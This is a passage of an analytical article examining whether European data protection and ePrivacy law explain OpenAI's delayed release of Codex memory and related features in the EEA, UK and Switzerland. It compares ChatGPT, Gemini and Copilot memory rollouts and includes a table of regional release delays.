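Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company's default settings to limit processing to the data necessary for each purpose. It doesn't require every optional feature to be off by default, but a company that turns memory on by default has to explain why memory is necessary in a product that works without it. The company can largely avoid this by leaving memory off by default.

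A company must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment identifies the risks and how the company will reduce them. The EU regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs, including new technology, sensitive data and large-scale processing, and two of them are usually enough to require an assessment. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office requires one when a company combines innovative technology with any of the other signs. A memory that summarises work records and private messages for many users would probably need an assessment.

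If a high risk remains after the company has done what it can to reduce it, the GDPR requires the company to consult the regulator before processing the data. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. A consultation could therefore cause a delay about as long as Codex's, but nothing in OpenAI's announcements suggests that one took place.

**Access and erasure.** People can ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, have it deleted. Codex users can largely do both themselves with the memory files on their own computers. The colleague in the Slack example can't, and OpenAI may be unable to find a sentence about them in a file on someone else's laptop.

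On a company account, the employer usually decides why and how staff data is used, and OpenAI processes it on the employer's behalf. The employer therefore has many of these duties and needs suitable contracts and controls before letting employees turn memory on.

### Reading data from the user's computer

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects information on people's devices and is the reason websites ask for permission to use cookies. Under Article 5(3), a company generally needs consent to store information on a device or read information already there, even if it isn't personal. One exception covers access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The UK has an equivalent rule in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations.

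Codex's memory feature reads saved threads from the disk and writes summaries to it. The European Data Protection Board said in guidelines completed in 2024 that the rule can apply when software processes information locally and then sends the result to a company's server. Keeping the finished memory files on the user's computer therefore doesn't exempt Codex from the rule.

Lawyers were already discussing how this might apply to AI agents. Two months before the Codex launch, Zhang and Zhu (2026) discussed applying cookie rules to AI memory stored on a user's device in *Memory as cookies?*. Their examples include new smartphones with a built-in agent that memorises the user's instructions by default.

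For Codex, much probably depends on whether the developer has asked for memory. When a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test, it has to read the test file. Rereading the saved thread six hours later to help with a future task is harder to call strictly necessary. If the developer has turned memory on, OpenAI can argue that they requested this rereading or consented to it. Both arguments would be much weaker if memory had been on by default.

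Suggestions raise the same problem, perhaps more sharply, because Codex appears to prepare them before the user requests anything, judging by logs that a Windows user posted in June. If a privacy review were the only reason for the delays, OpenAI would probably be at least as careful with suggestions as with memory. Yet its June settings page gives a regional limit only for memory. This is weak evidence against a purely legal explanation, because OpenAI may have used different defaults in Europe.

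### The case for a legal explanation

Some writers present the legal explanation as fact. Two days after the launch, Vaughan called the exclusion "a regulatory compliance decision" because Codex processes the content of sessions to make memories. In June, Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* said the European default reflected "stricter regional privacy requirements". Both inferences are reasonable, but the OpenAI documentation and changelog entry they describe don't give these reasons.

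The choice of countries is better evidence. The EU, the UK and Switzerland have closely related data protection laws. Purely EU laws such as the AI Act don't explain why OpenAI treated all three alike, since the UK and Switzerland are outside the EU. Language doesn't explain it either, since the UK could have used the American version as it was.

The default settings can't explain the delay. Memory was already off by default in the countries that got it first, so in that respect the April version already suited Europe. The June changelog doesn't describe any redesign for European users. If legal work caused the delay, it was probably work that users wouldn't see, such as an impact assessment, changes to privacy notices, or procedures for handling user requests.

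OpenAI also had reasons to be careful. Italy's data protection regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and the most serious breaches of the GDPR can cost a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. A company facing penalties that large might delay a feature its lawyers think is probably legal until they are more certain.

### Memory that Europeans already had

By April 2026, Europeans had been using ChatGPT's memory for well over a year, but its first version had also arrived late. In a forum thread called *When memory will be aviable in Europe?* (2024), users complained about the wait until the feature appeared around the beginning of September 2024. One user guessed that the GDPR was responsible but couldn't see which part of the feature violated it. Some found that memory worked if they used a VPN (a service that can make a user appear to be in another country) to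 connect through the United States. In that case, at least, the software was ready and OpenAI was restricting it by location.

OpenAI's next big change to ChatGPT's memory, which let it draw on all of a user's past conversations, also reached Europe and the UK later. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025) reported on 10 April 2025 that it was coming to Plus and Pro users outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. On 9 May, 29 days later, OpenAI said in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that the rollout to subscribers in those countries was complete.

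When OpenAI later gave free users a lighter version, European users saw a prompt first, while elsewhere it turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, according to The Decoder (2025). This is a clearer case of a special European default than the Codex one, and OpenAI may have chosen it with consent rules in mind.

These precedents show that OpenAI could offer memory in Europe, but not that it could reuse the same legal work for Codex. Codex threads can include a company's code and messages from colleagues who have never used Codex, and OpenAI would have needed to consider the risks this creates separately.

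The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported that Google, by contrast, turned on memory in its Gemini assistant by default there and let users turn it off in the settings. Gemini can store details such as a person's name, job, hobbies and location. Google also let Europeans import their memories and chat history from other assistants. Google's European users, too, got both features later than its American users.

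Google launched with memory on, so European law evidently didn't force every company to start with it off, though the launch doesn't mean regulators had approved it. Google may have relied on a different legal basis or been willing to take more risk. The products also differ, since Gemini's memory is based on chats, whereas Codex's can include whatever the agent found while working on the user's computer.

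GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a narrower memory than Codex. In March 2026, GitHub announced that this memory would be on by default for all individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Each memory covers one repository and mainly concerns the code, such as its conventions and which files depend on each other, and Copilot checks it against the current code before using it. This design should raise fewer privacy questions than a shared folder of personal preferences and past work, though code repositories can also contain personal data.

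### How often OpenAI releases features in Europe later

Memory is one of several features that reached Europe and the UK late. The table shows how long subscribers there waited after each feature's first release. The last date comes from Sina's *OpenAI全球开放ChatGPT Plus版Dots 扩大欧洲经济区、英国及瑞士用户访问权限* (2026), which reported the wider release of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents.

| Feature | First release | Release in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | Wait |
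|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's memory of past chats** | 10 April 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 29 days |
| **Codex memory** | 16 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 61 days |
| **Computer use on Macs** | 16 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 61 days |
| **Chronicle** | 20 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 57 days |
| **Computer use on Windows** | 29 May 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 18 days |
| **Computer History** | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 7 days |
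| **Dots for Pro users** | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 days |

The four Codex features that arrived on 16 June had first come out on three different dates. Separate legal reviews would be unlikely to all finish in the same week, so it is more likely that OpenAI reviewed the features together, or held those it had already cleared until it could announce a single European release.

Computer use isn't a memory feature, but privacy law could have delayed it for much the same reasons. It lets Codex see the user's screen, which can show private messages, health information or bank details. Privacy law could also have delayed Record & Replay, which needs computer use and records the user demonstrating a task. OpenAI released it on 18 June, again excluding these regions, two days after computer use became available there.

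ChatGPT Sites is a better counterexample. It lets users make small websites and apps, and from 9 July they could publish them for anyone to see, except in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes. Privacy may have played a part, but OpenAI would also have had to consider the rules on illegal content and complaints that apply to companies hosting public websites.

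OpenAI doesn't delay every feature that handles personal data, either. On the same day, it launched ChatGPT Work in all supported regions, even though it can use connected apps and files and run scheduled tasks. Composer predictions, which suggest the user's next message in Codex, also launched in all supported regions in October and were on by default. They use only the current thread, so they probably needed less preparation than a feature that builds a lasting record.

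OpenAI delayed memory for Enterprise and Edu customers everywhere, including in the United States, so European law can't explain that delay either. More likely, large organisations wanted administrative controls and contract terms before their members could use it. Both reasons sometimes applied to European companies. In June, for example, OpenAI gave Enterprise customers computer use but still excluded the three regions.

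Some delays affect every country outside the United States, not just Europe and the UK. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026, it started with Plus and Pro users in the United States and planned to add other countries over the following weeks. Users in Canada and Japan had to wait too, regardless of their privacy laws. Starting with one country lets a company find faults and measure costs before millions more people use a feature.

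### How much of the delay each reason explains

The law probably explains most of the choice of countries. It clearly covers memory, and it is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI has repeatedly grouped the UK and Switzerland with the EU. It explains the length of the delay less well, because an impact assessment has no fixed duration and a company can do one while it is still building the feature.

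OpenAI made a commercial decision to give most users the features in April and finish the European version afterwards, even if all the remaining work was legal compliance. The GDPR required it to prepare before processing Europeans' data, but OpenAI could have held the whole release until the European version was ready.

The one-week wait for Computer History suggests that this work can be nearly complete by launch day. OpenAI had released Chronicle in the same countries two months earlier and may have reused much of that review. The wait for dots was then 64 days, so the waits weren't steadily getting shorter. They may depend on how new each feature is, since dots can act continuously on a user's behalf, which raises questions that Computer History doesn't.

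Caution is the hardest of these reasons to measure, because outsiders can't distinguish it from legal necessity. An extra month of legal work, for example, might have been needed to meet a clear requirement, or it might only have reduced a small risk of a fine. Only OpenAI's internal records or correspondence with a regulator could show how much of the 61-day delay came from each.
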